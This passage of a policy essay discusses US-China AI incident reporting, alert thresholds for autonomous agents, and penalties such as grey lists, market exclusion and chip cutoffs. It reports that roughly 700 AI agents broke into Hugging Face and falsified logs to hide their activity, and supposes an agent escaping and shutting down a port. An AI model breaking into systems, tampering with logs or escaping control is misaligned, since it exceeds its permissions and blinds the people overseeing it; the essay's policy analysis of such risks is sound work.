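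Existing reporting duties would miss many incidents. The United States has no federal reporting law for frontier developers, and state laws generally require a report only when actual harm has occurred. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. But it wrote that rule mainly for attacks on its own networks, so a Chinese laboratory whose agent broke into an American server might not have to report the break-in. Companies also can't report incidents they don't notice. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that the nearly 700 agents involved in the Hugging Face break-in tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A reporting duty should therefore come with a duty to keep records that the agents cannot alter.

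Experts disagree on what should trigger an alert. Triolo suggests unauthorised access by an autonomous agent, while Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A repeat of the Hugging Face break-in across the Pacific would probably meet Triolo's threshold but not the one Chan expects. Triolo's lower threshold is better for early warning, because nobody can tell in the first hour how far an agent will get.

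Domestic reports would also make an alert believable. If an American AI agent shut down a Chinese port, Chinese officials would want to know whether it was an accident or an attack. US officials who had the developer's records could tell them when the agent escaped and which systems it affected. Without the records, US officials could only deny responsibility, as an attacker would.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a coordinating group with subgroups of technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and industry representatives, and a joint review after each incident. Trade negotiators would be unlikely to manage that work themselves.

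### Penalties for states

Publicity is the easiest form of pressure to apply. An institution would not need countries' consent to publish the names of those that refuse inspections or fail to supervise their developers. Being named can hurt a country if investors react. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls. IMF economists estimated in 2021 that being listed reduces a country's capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. A similar list for AI could put strong pressure on Malaysia, where doubts about US licences were enough to hold up loans for data centres. It would have little effect on the United States or China, whose AI companies can raise most of their money at home.

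Loss of market access would affect developers more directly. Members could refuse models from countries that do not supervise their laboratories, much as ports turn away unsafe ships. But their own companies would also lose access to those models, as Europeans did when the US government suspended Anthropic's models in June. The threat is credible only if it comes from a large market, so the EU could try it, but Singapore is probably too small. China could not use it against the United States because leading American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic already do not offer their models in China.

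Cutting off chip supply is the strongest penalty against a host state that imports all its chips, though it works slowly. The United States can impose it alone or with its allies, but nobody can impose it on the United States.

Threatening to withhold chips puts little pressure on China, because the United States already withholds its best chips for reasons of rivalry and China would lose little more by neglecting its duties. The threat would become effective again only if the United States first offered better chips in return for verified safety commitments. Further cuts could also provoke retaliation. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* mentions Chinese controls on rare earths and on other minerals such as gallium and germanium.

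When a state fails to keep its commitments, somebody has to decide whether it is hiding chips and deserves punishment, or lacks the staff to track them and needs help. In the nuclear system, inspectors report to the IAEA's 35-member board, which can refer a state to the Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006. For AI chips, BIS investigates, judges and punishes, and a government that thinks BIS has made a mistake cannot appeal to a neutral body.
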